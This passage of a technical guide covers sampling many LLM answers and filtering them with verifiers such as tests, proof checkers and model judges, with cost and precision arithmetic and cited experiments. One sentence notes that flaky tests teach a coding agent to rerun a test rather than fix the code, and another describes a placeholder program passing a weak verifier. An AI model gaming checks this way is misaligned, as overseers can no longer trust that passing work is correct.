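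The best number of samples can be finite only because tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks were equally hard, every accepted answer would have the same chance of being right, so if one accepted answer was worth having, the pipeline should keep sampling until it got one. In the researchers' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of samples for them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and 13% of samples for them are correct. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. From these figures one can calculate that an accepted answer is right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

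The first sample passes the check on about 90% of the easy tasks, so later samples go mostly to hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The precision of all submitted answers falls from 84% with one sample to 72% with unlimited samples. The best number of attempts is two if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, one if it does four times as much harm, and zero if it does ten times as much.

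Applying the success formula to the average accuracy of 56% would have predicted a precision of 84% at every N. The correct method is to apply the formula to each task and average the results, which requires several samples per task.

The limit of five attempts is not a general rule. Stroebl and colleagues found that precision fell quickly with more attempts for some models but slowly for others, such as the Code Llama family. For the models where it fell slowly, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why the models differed. These models are all old, and current ones solve nearly all HumanEval tasks, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

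### Proof checkers and tests

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It accepts practically no wrong proofs, so f is close to 0 and the ceiling is close to 100%. Success is then 1 − (1 − t × p)^N, which keeps rising as N grows on every problem the generator has some chance of solving. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 Lean proofs from Llama 3 models for each of 130 math problems. With enough samples, even the 8-billion-parameter model solved more of the problems than GPT-4o did in one attempt. However, a checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, so if someone has mistranslated the original question into Lean, a valid proof may answer a different question.

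Software tests are less reliable, both in accepting wrong answers and in rejecting correct ones. Brown and colleagues report that the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the same tests identified the successful attempts and graded them, so f was zero by definition. A programmer with a new bug has no such tests and would have to choose among the 250 attempts with a verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong one.

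Tests can also reject correct solutions. The researchers ran the tests for 122 programming contest problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. More sampling can make up for this as long as some correct solutions pass. If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, t is zero for that question and more sampling won't help.

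### Coverage and the accuracy of submitted answers

Without such a checker, coverage is a poor guide to a pipeline's accuracy. On 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues raised the smaller Llama 3 model's coverage from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. To select an answer, they tried majority voting, which picks the most common one, and a reward model. The accuracy of the selected answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Voting cannot select a correct answer that appears in only 1% of the samples, and the reward model did not select it either.

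Coverage grows more slowly than average accuracy suggests. The same Llama model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems. This figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The gap between coverage and submitted accuracy persists in newer models. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two small open models generate 128 candidates per problem and then score their own work. The best method scored candidates in random groups of four, repeated this with new groups, and averaged the scores. It beat the strongest alternative by 2 to 7 percentage points on math and puzzles, but its accuracy was still 14.3 points below coverage on average across math,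 puzzles and code.

Repeating the scoring many times made the rankings more consistent but did not close that gap, because some wrong answers kept outscoring correct ones. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that such systematic errors account for 91% to 99% of the remaining gap at large budgets.

The strongest models can also gain from better selection. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on long tasks, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts is 13.0 points above the single-attempt rate for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points above it for Claude Fable 5.1. A verifier would have to recognize the successful attempt every time to capture the full gain, so a real one would capture only part of it.

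If a pipeline submits the highest-scoring answer instead of any accepted answer, its accuracy with enough samples approaches the precision of the highest-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than a/s. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, submitting the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% when language models accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single accept-or-reject verdict per candidate.

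### Comparing ways to spend the same budget

One alternative to repeated sampling is to pay for a stronger model, and a fair comparison of the two has to include the cost of checking. In 2024, Brown and colleagues used the prices of the time to compare five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite with single attempts by two stronger models.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
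|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The cheap model's apparent easy win is in coverage: at least one of its attempts was correct on 29.6% of issues. To match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a verifier would have to pick a correct attempt on 90% of those issues. About $40 was left over to pay for that verifier, so the cheap model might still have been the better buy, but the table alone isn't enough to tell.

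#### Majority voting

Where answers are short enough to compare, such as numbers, voting needs no verifier. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with a language model that writes out a check of each solution. When only solutions were counted, the verifier looked far better, matching voting with a quarter as many. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, and the verifier made 32 checks per solution, so one fully checked solution could take as much computation as 65 unchecked ones.

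At equal compute, voting beat the verifier over most of the range. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The verifier eventually won because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions and because the majority is often wrong on hard problems. On the hardest problems, the verifier's relative advantage reached 30% at an equal number of solutions. Singhi and colleagues recommend that people using a verifier increase the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution.

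The result changes when verification takes little compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small model to read a solution and output a single score without generating any text. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute used to generate them, while having a large verifier write one check of each would have added more than 150%. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard math competition, the 32-billion-parameter generator was right 51.9% of the time in a single pass. Voting over 32 solutions raised this to 66.6%, while submitting the highest-scoring solution gave only 60.8%. Adding up the scores behind each distinct answer and submitting the one with the largest total gave 68.8%.

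The small model was a poor judge by itself but useful for correcting the vote. The large verifier did better only once the compute budget exceeded roughly what it takes to generate 35 solutions. Voting can't be used for bug reports, essays and most code, because two correct candidates are rarely identical and so there are no matching answers to count.

#### Writing a better candidate

A budget can also go toward using the verifier's criticism. Tomihari and Ichikawa's method generates three more programs, one that repairs the best candidate, one that repairs the runner-up, and one that takes a different approach. It discards any of these that fail the public tests before choosing again.

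All five initial candidates from Gemma 4, an open model from Google, were wrong on 117 of 1,055 programming problems. The method submitted a correct solution to 18 of these (15%). With Qwen3-32B, an older open model, it did so for 7 of 215 such problems (3%). But with Gemma, the method also submitted wrong answers to 18 problems for which the original pool contained a correct one, so its final accuracy equaled the original coverage.

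The experiment does not show whether the criticism itself helped. Tomihari and Ichikawa compared their method with selection from the original pool, but not with drawing three more samples without criticism, which might also have solved some of these problems. They also did not equalize compute. Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, their method tied with plain selection in four and lost in three, mostly by small margins. A team considering this approach should first compare it with drawing the same number of extra samples without criticism.

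#### Spreading attempts over many questions

Most products answer many questions from one budget, and sampling each question until the verifier accepts an answer can use up most of that budget on a few hard ones. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose attempting every question once, removing those that pass, and repeating with the rest. A failed attempt is evidence that a question is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a new question. They prove that no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more questions on average for the same budget. With an imperfect verifier, the advantage remains as long as t is greater than f.

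Iyengar tested a related policy, which stops working on a problem at its first accepted answer and uses the attempts saved on problems that don't have one yet. In simulations on programming contest problems, it raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. The gain was small because most of the problems were too hard for any of the generators. Each further round also concentrates the attempts on harder problems, where accepted answers are least reliable. If wrong answers are harmful, a team should stop after a few rounds even if it has money left.

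### Choosing the allocation from a pilot

The best use of a budget depends on the task, so Iyengar proposes choosing how to use it by running a pilot on a small set of questions with known answers. The generator typically produces 8 to 64 samples per question, and the verifier judges each one. A statistical model then estimates how difficulty, t and f vary, and how often different generators fail on the same questions. A planner applies the success formula to every combination of generators, number of samples, and number of checks or acceptance threshold that fits the budget, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

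The experiments used public data from seven benchmarks, covering 26 models and 175 agent systems. In each allocation test, the planner learned from half of the tasks and Iyengar scored its choice on the other half. The planner's choice came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

| Rule | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
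|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.02 (GPQA) | 0.82 (CodeContests) |
| Always use the strongest model | 0.94 (CodeContests) | 12.72 (MATH) |
| Scale solutions faster than checks | 0.05 (MATH-500) | 11.95 (MATH) |
| One check per candidate | 0.10 (MATH-500) | 2.58 (GPQA) |
| Nine checks per candidate | 1.69 (MATH-500) | 3.84 (GPQA) |

The two losses of about 12 points are less serious than they look, because they come largely from budgets too small for even one sample from the strongest model, where the rule submitted nothing. At the smallest budget, the planner bought three samples from a model with 8 billion parameters and reached 36%. At large budgets, using the strongest model was close to optimal. With real tests on CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, the planner's advantage over the rule was only about 0.3 points, which could be chance. If all models had cost the same per token,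 the strongest one would have been the best choice there.

The rule of scaling solutions faster than checks is adapted from advice by Singhi and colleagues, who studied a single generator, so its failure on MATH is only weak evidence against their original claim. More checks per candidate helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, which explains why neither minimal nor maximal checking works everywhere.

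The planner ranks options better than it predicts results. On CodeContests, its worst prediction at a given budget was off by 3 to 8 points on average, but its choices lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points because most of the error was common to all the options. Its forecasts are therefore too inaccurate to quote as expected accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the planner that assumed the same t for every issue lost 2.4 points, while a version that let both rates vary between issues lost 0.3.

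The evidence is also limited because the verifier for the MATH results was simulated with chosen error rates, and most of the generators date from 2024 or earlier. The formula assumes that samples for the same question are independent, which near-duplicate answers violate. The pilot also has to resemble later use. When Iyengar calibrated on the oldest agent systems and predicted the performance of newer ones, every forecasting method that began with a small pilot gave forecasts that were far too low.

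Even without the planner, a pilot can show whether sampling could match a stronger model. The share of accepted answers that are correct, calculated for each question and then averaged over the questions, estimates the precision ceiling. If the stronger model's single-pass accuracy is clearly higher than this ceiling, no number of samples will close the gap, and the money is better spent on the stronger model or on a verifier with a lower f.

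## Building the generation step and the checking step

A verifier can only remove candidates, so a team building a pipeline should start with the generator and prompt it to list every plausible candidate, including doubtful ones it would leave out of a finished report.

### Generating the candidates

A list of candidates that would make a poor final product can still be a good first step. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared two code reviewers, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 pull requests with 1,505 review comments that engineers had verified. The coding agent Claude Code wrote 5,980 comments, with 29% recall and 7% precision. The paper's own system, which includes a filter, wrote 889 comments, with 20% recall and 34% precision. Its F1 was 0.25, compared with 0.12 for Claude Code.

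If the strong verifier from the earlier sections (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) then checked both lists, the longer one would reach an F1 of 0.32 and the shorter one 0.30, because the longer list began with 134 more real findings. However, Claude Code had already used about 15 times as many tokens, and the verifier would have to check 5,980 comments instead of 889. The longer list is the better starting point only if checking takes little compute and f is as low as 0.1.

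Dividing the work helps ensure that the generator covers all of the input. In OpenCodeReview, fixed rules give each changed file its own agent and a checklist for that type of file, so no agent chooses which files to review. The system also skips generated code, test fixtures and any file whose changes would fill more than 80% of the model's context window. A bug in a skipped file never becomes a candidate, so the pipeline should at least report which files it skipped.

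Pooling the results of several searches raises recall because a single search misses a lot. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested this on pull requests with about 950 known changes that a reviewer should have requested. Only 27 of these changes turned up in all five runs of one model. Pooling ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised recall from 14% to 30%, and most of the gain in F1 came from the first five. Precision stayed at about 17%, probably because another model call merged the ten reviews into one and dropped some weak comments.

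Repeating the same search doesn't always help. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a model wrote programs and then revised them after a review. With one reviewer, 77% of the programs passed their tests, and with two identical reviewers 75% did. It therefore seems sensible to give each search a different assignment, such as security, error handling or the callers of a changed function, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

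#### Making candidates specific

Each candidate should state a location, a claim, the conditions under which the failure occurs, and the evidence. Without these, a verifier has nothing to refute. *SWR-Bench* examined 100 false alarms and classed 16 as vague. One advised the programmer to verify new logic but named no flaw. A more specific false alarm warned that unpacking a particular variable could raise a type error. A verifier could have rejected it easily, since the same change defined the variable as a type that is safe to unpack.

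OpenCodeReview enforces part of this by requiring a code snippet with every comment. It searches for the snippet in the changed lines, then in the whole file, and uses a model to locate it only if both searches fail.

#### Removing duplicates

The pipeline should merge duplicate candidates before checking, so that it doesn't check the same claim twice. Two candidates can usually be treated as duplicates if a single fix would resolve both. A shared line number is not enough, because one line can contain two faults, and merging them would lose one. The merged candidate should keep the most specific wording and evidence.

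Repetition across runs is weak evidence that a claim is true. Several runs of one model can make the same mistake, and many real faults turn up in only one run. In *SWR-Bench*, keeping only the findings that all five runs produced would have left 27 real ones.

### When to stop searching

Each further search tends to find fewer new real faults, because there are only so many and earlier searches have found the easy ones, while the number of possible wrong claims is practically unlimited. For example, suppose a codebase has 50 faults, and each search finds each fault with probability 0.5 and also produces 30 new wrong reports.

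| Search | New real faults | New wrong reports | Share of new reports that are real | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 30 | 29% | 75% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 30 | 17% | 88% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 30 | 9% | 94% |

The decline can be steeper in practice. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. On average, the first review found 2.6 planted errors and made 5.2 false reports. A second review in a fresh context found only 0.4 more planted errors and made 4.5 more false reports, so the share of new reports that were real fell from about a third to 9%. Duplicates rose from 15% to 30% of all findings. Recall rose from 53% to 62%, but it would have reached 78% if every error had been equally easy to find. Some of the "false" reports may describe real flaws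 that nobody planted, so these precision figures are probably a little low.

Song concludes that one review is best, judging by F1 with no verifier afterwards. A second review could be worthwhile with a verifier, using the earlier section's values, in which a real finding was worth 110 minutes to its reader and a false alarm wasted 15. Without a verifier, the second review would gain 47 minutes per item and waste 67. With the strong verifier, it would gain 43 and waste 7, so it would be worthwhile if the search and the checking of about five new candidates cost less than 36 minutes of a programmer's time.

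In general, another search pays as long as

t × new real × V > f × new wrong × C + cost of the search and its checks

where V is the net value of a real finding and C the cost of a false alarm. A team can estimate the new real and new wrong findings by running several searches on a labeled pilot set. The prompt should also allow an empty answer. Song attributes many of the later false reports to the pressure to find something, and describes a second review that produced seven new findings of which one was real. The rest included style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

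### Kinds of verifier

| Verifier | True accept rate (t) | False accept rate (f) | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exact rule | High if the candidate fits the required form, otherwise 0 | Near 0 | Very low, once the candidate is in that form |
| Tests and execution | Falls if tests demand one particular solution | Depends on what the tests cover | Low to moderate |
| Comparison with a source | Falls if the source is incomplete | Low if the source is right and relevant | A search and a short model call |
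| Model that reasons before its verdict | Varies | Varies, often higher for plausible errors | High |
| Model that only outputs a score | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Very low |

Cheap and exact checks should come first, so that the expensive ones see fewer candidates. But every added check also rejects some correct work.

Tests vary widely in what they catch. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three types. An end-to-end test follows a user through a whole task, such as buying an item, and can catch a broken feature whose parts all pass their own tests. A property test generates thousands of inputs, looking for one that breaks a general rule, such as that decoding an encoded value returns the original. A differential test runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It suits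 migrations, but it misses any bug that both versions share and rejects intended changes unless someone lists them.

Tests that fail at random lower t, and Osmani warns that they also teach an agent to rerun the test instead of fixing the code. Even tests written by experts sometimes reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks in the final set, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

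A model that reasons before its verdict can follow an argument that no test covers, but it has to generate that reasoning for every candidate. A scoring model, such as the one Montgomery and colleagues trained, skips this step. The price of checking varies widely among models that reason. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) needed to check thousands of proofs and estimated that GPT-5.4 would cost about $4,800. They instead used an open model on their own machines. It finished in under an hour and was about 93.5% accurate on a sample.

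### The decision rule

A verifier's instructions need a rule for candidates it can neither confirm nor refute. Under "discard unless proved", the verifier rejects them, and under "keep unless refuted", it accepts them. The two rules can produce very different lists from the same model and evidence.

Take the 100 reports from the earlier example, with 40 real faults, 60 wrong reports and 10 further faults that the generator missed. Suppose the verifier reaches these findings:

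| | Proved | Cannot tell | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong reports (60) | 3 | 24 | 33 |

The "discard unless proved" rule keeps 29 reports, with 90% precision and 52% recall, while "keep unless refuted" keeps 65, with 58% precision and 76% recall. Both have an F1 of 0.66, so F1 is no help in choosing between them. "Keep unless refuted" keeps 12 more real faults and 24 more false alarms, so it is better if finding one real fault matters more than avoiding two false alarms.

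OpenCodeReview uses the lenient rule. Its filter removes a comment only if the changed lines directly contradict it, and keeps comments about code outside the filter's input. The filter never adds comments, and if the system cannot parse the filter's output, the system keeps every comment. The comparison with Claude Code tested whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the higher precision came from this filter. Passing the filter also doesn't prove that a comment is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents in economic theory, notes that an error shared by the model that proposes a claim and the model that tries to refute it would go undetected.

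Zhang and colleagues show how much the rule can matter. They audited the 82 programs that grade answers in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. One model reported 723 suspected defects, and a second tried to refute each one, treating any doubt as a refutation, which left 158. The researchers then built and ran counterexamples for 70 of these. The tests confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the benchmark's own solution did not earn full marks on the researchers' machines, and one failed to run. The audit finds 27 of the 82 graders faulty if only confirmed defects count, and 62 if every report that survived the second model's review counts.

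Nobody tested the 565 reports that the second model rejected, so the number of real defects among them is unknown. The model rejected 83% of them on the grounds that they described intended behavior or overstated the severity. Overstated severity is a poor reason to reject a report, because a real defect should stay on the list with a lower rating.

The lenient rule suits a list of bug reports, because a wrong rejection is final. A stricter rule makes sense when the generator can try again, especially if it builds on what the verifier accepts. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check each step of a chain of reasoning, where a wrong step that passes can corrupt everything after it. Even there, an f of zero can be too strict, because for some classes of verifier, the paper proves that allowing one more wrong acceptance can prevent an arbitrarily large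 number of wrong rejections.

A common strict rule for proofs is to run the check several times and reject the proof if any run reports an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) explains that a model often overlooks errors but seldom invents them, so a single error report is stronger evidence than a majority of approvals. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) makes the number of runs adjustable, since each extra run catches more errors but can also reject more correct proofs.

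### Setting a threshold from a labeled sample

A score needs a threshold, but the right threshold can't be read off the scores alone, because a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being correct. To find out what the scores mean, a team can label a sample of actual candidates, group them by score and count how many in each group are correct. Here is an invented sample of 200 candidates, of which 80 are correct.

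| Score | Real | Wrong | Share real | Share real if the base rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 44 | 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 24 | 29% | 6% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 6 | 34 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.0–0.2 | 2 | 46 | 4% | 1% |

With the costs used earlier, a finding is worth showing if it has more than a 12% chance of being correct. The threshold should therefore be 0.2, which removes only the bottom group. If we assume the generator missed 20 further faults, maximizing F1 would raise the threshold to 0.6 and discard another 16 real findings.

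The last column shows the effect of a sample with a higher base rate than real use. Lowering the base rate from 40% to 10% divides the odds in every row by six. The 12% rule then raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, although the verifier is the same. A team that has collected extra real bugs for its sample has to make this correction.

Small groups also give uncertain estimates. Six real findings out of 40 is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 29%, so this sample is too small to show whether the 0.2–0.4 group belongs above the threshold. The team should label more candidates near the threshold, and measure the final t and f on candidates it didn't use to choose that threshold.

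### When "cannot tell" should go to a person

With two thresholds, the pipeline can accept candidates with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to a person. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, C the cost of delivering a wrong one, V the value of delivering a correct one and h the cost of having a person check it. If that person is always right, checking is better than delivering the candidate unchecked when h is less than (1 − p) × C, and better than discarding it when h is less than p × V.

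If V is 110 minutes, C is 15 and h is 10, a person should check candidates whose p is between 9% and 33%. In the sample above, these are the two groups between 0.2 and 0.6. If a false alarm wasted 200 minutes instead of 15, perhaps because another program acts on it automatically, the upper limit would rise to 95% and the person would check every group except the lowest.

The second check can also be a model or test that takes more resources to run. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyzes this arrangement by tracking the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections and how often the pipeline uses the second check. Lowering both error rates may require running the second check more often. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the third verdict differently, letting the verifier challenge the most doubtful part of an answer and ask for a better justification.

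A verifier that can only accept or reject may reject when it is uncertain. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested a verifier that reviews an agent's steps before the agent carries them out. When the verifier was also allowed to defer, it deferred on a large share of the long sequences that it would otherwise have rejected. But it was still biased toward rejection. When it did decide, it wrongly rejected 16% of correct single steps and 75% of correct eight-step sequences.

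The same confusion arises when a model compares claims with a source. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore uses the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and allows "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. For example, a source that gives 1920 as a company's founding year refutes the claim that the company was founded in 1850. If the source doesn't mention the founding, the verdict is "insufficient".

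### Systems that write their own verifiers

Executable checks take little compute to run but are slow to write by hand, so researchers have tried having models write them. AutoPyVerifier (2026) does this by learning from labeled answers, while Veritas (2026) uses only the task.

#### AutoPyVerifier

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with a set of model answers labeled right or wrong. A model drafts several small sets of Python functions, each testing one property of an answer. By default, an answer must pass every function in the set. The system then picks a promising set and calls the same model as a critic, showing it some of the answers that the set wrongly accepted or rejected. The critic describes the set's loopholes and excessive restrictions, and a further call writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1, preferring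 fewer functions in a tie. The final sets had between one and six functions.

The table gives the F1 of the checks that GPT-5.4 wrote for answers by GPT-4.1. The last column gives the F1 of the same checks on answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark | First draft | After the search | On Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (math) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
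| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

These scores measure how well the checks match the labels, not the F1 of a whole pipeline. They are also optimistic, because the GPT-4.1 scores come from the best run on the same labeled answers that guided the search. Gemini answered the same questions, so neither result shows how the checks would do on new ones.

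Some of the gains may not be real. The published figures appear to be averages of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, so a set that rejected every answer would score 38.8 by that measure. Three of the five models started at exactly that score. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 25.7 to 39.5, which are the scores for accepting every answer and rejecting every answer, respectively. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka include a bonus for sets that correctly classify more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, but they make the final selection by F1. Anyone using this method should require a minimum t and a maximum f.

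#### Veritas

Veritas writes a verifier before any candidate exists, without labeled answers or a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues give a coding agent the task, a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct from incorrect candidates, such as checking the type of an error instead of its exact message. The system then tests the verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent can rewrite it once.

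In one task from a science benchmark, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files included a placeholder program that always returned the center of the plate. A coding agent without the Veritas additions wrote a verifier that only checked whether the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm of each, so the placeholder failed.

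The researchers compared the verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official tests, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A missing verdict counted as wrong. All the systems in the table used the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
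|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Two runs of the same ordinary agent on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, more than any lead in the table. The researchers also developed Veritas on tasks from the first two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

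The errors that remain are mostly wrong rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of the wrong answers made by cutting or corrupting a correct one. Most of these candidates were artificial, and real attempts may be harder to judge. When the official tests err, they tend to accept wrong solutions, so a few of the apparent wrong rejections may be correct.

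*VerifierBench* (2026) tested model-written verifiers and found that wrong rejections were concentrated in a few tasks, with 88% to 96% coming from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task. The Veritas trial run tries only candidates that should fail, so it would not catch these verifiers unless it also included at least one known correct solution.

### How each step goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
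|---|---|---|
| Vague candidates | The verifier often answers "cannot tell", or approves reports that name no failure | Send them back for a location and a failing case |
| Duplicates counted as agreement | A wrong claim ranks highly because several searches repeated it | Merge duplicates before ranking |
| A verifier that accepts nearly everything | Deliberately wrong candidates pass | Make it identify the evidence for each step |
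| A verifier that rejects unusual but correct work | Correct candidates fail when they use a different method | Add such cases to the instructions and the test set |

The proof checker that Petrov and colleagues used made the last two errors. It first compared a solution's final answer with the known one, and then judged whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The researchers compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4 and inspected the 17 disagreements by hand. The checker was right in four and wrong in 13, which gives the accuracy of 93.5%. This is an upper estimate because nobody looked for cases where both models made the same mistake.

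In ten of the 13 errors, the checker accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of these solutions used an approach that could plausibly have led to a full proof, so the checker seems to have accepted them because the approach was promising. Deleting one necessary step from a correct proof and checking it again would reveal this problem, which overall acceptance rates would not show.

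In the other three, the checker was too strict. Two solutions used the same kind of argument several times without spelling out the analogy each time, which is normal in mathematical writing. The third was for a geometry problem that had been mistranslated. The solution correctly pointed out the mistake and added an assumption to recover the intended problem, and the checker rejected it for that assumption.

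## What information the verifier should be given

A verifier's t and f depend on its underlying model and on the information it is given. Besides the candidate, a pipeline can supply four kinds of context.

| Kind of context | Example for a bug report | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the thing judged | The repository, the output of a test | t rises, f falls, or both |
| Requirements | The specification, company policy | t rises and f falls where correctness depends on them |
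| The generator's reasoning or conversation | The session that produced the report | Both may rise, because a wrong candidate arrives with an argument in its favor |
| Earlier verdicts | Another reviewer's "confirmed" | Both move toward the earlier verdict |

Evidence and requirements can help a verifier tell correct candidates from wrong ones, while the generator's reasoning and earlier verdicts may only make it more or less likely to accept a candidate, correct or not.

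### Evidence about the thing judged

Evidence matters most for candidates that the verifier could otherwise neither confirm nor refute. In the previous section's example of 100 reports, these were 12 of the 40 real faults and 24 of the 60 wrong reports. Suppose that access to the repository lets the verifier judge half of each group correctly. Under "discard unless proved", it accepts 32 real faults instead of 26, so t rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and f stays at 0.05. Under "keep unless refuted", it rejects 12 more wrong reports, so f falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and t stays at 0.95. A team that measured only the rate that stayed the same might conclude that the evidence made no difference.

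Most early attempts at automated code review gave the model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but the model can't see how the change affects the rest of the codebase. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported on a GPT-5 reviewer that had access to the whole repository and could run code. Human evaluators judged its reviews of recent commits to popular open-source projects. With only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and code execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Changing only the instructions, from reporting just the most certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, mostly traded missed issues for false alarms.

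Dedicated training for code review improved the results further. OpenAI's specialized reviewers have both that training and wider access, so only the comparison between the two GPT-5 setups separates the effect of context from the effect of training. Even that comparison changes two things at once, access to the repository and the ability to run code. It also tests a reviewer that finds its own candidates, so it doesn't measure t and f for a separate verifier.

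*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how evidence affects a judge. Its system, VERA, scores whether the reasoning behind a coding answer is correct. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is an old, small model that can search the web when the reasoning makes a technical claim, such as how a library function behaves. The table gives the probability that VERA scored a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one, counting ties as half, so 50% is chance.

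| Material | With evidence checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 69% | 65% |
| Fixing real software issues | 64% | 48% |
| Summarizing code | 71% | 63% |
| Detecting bugs | 72% | 67% |

Scores fell on all four sets, but the size of the drop on the set of real software issues is uncertain because that set contains only 21 correct pieces of reasoning.

Missing evidence seems to raise f more than it lowers t, since a plausible claim tends to pass when the verifier has nothing to check it against. Li and colleagues collected 1,069 wrong verdicts by three older evaluators and had GPT-5.2 classify the causes. Of the errors it attributed to missing evidence, 85% were high scores for wrong reasoning, compared with 66% of all the errors.

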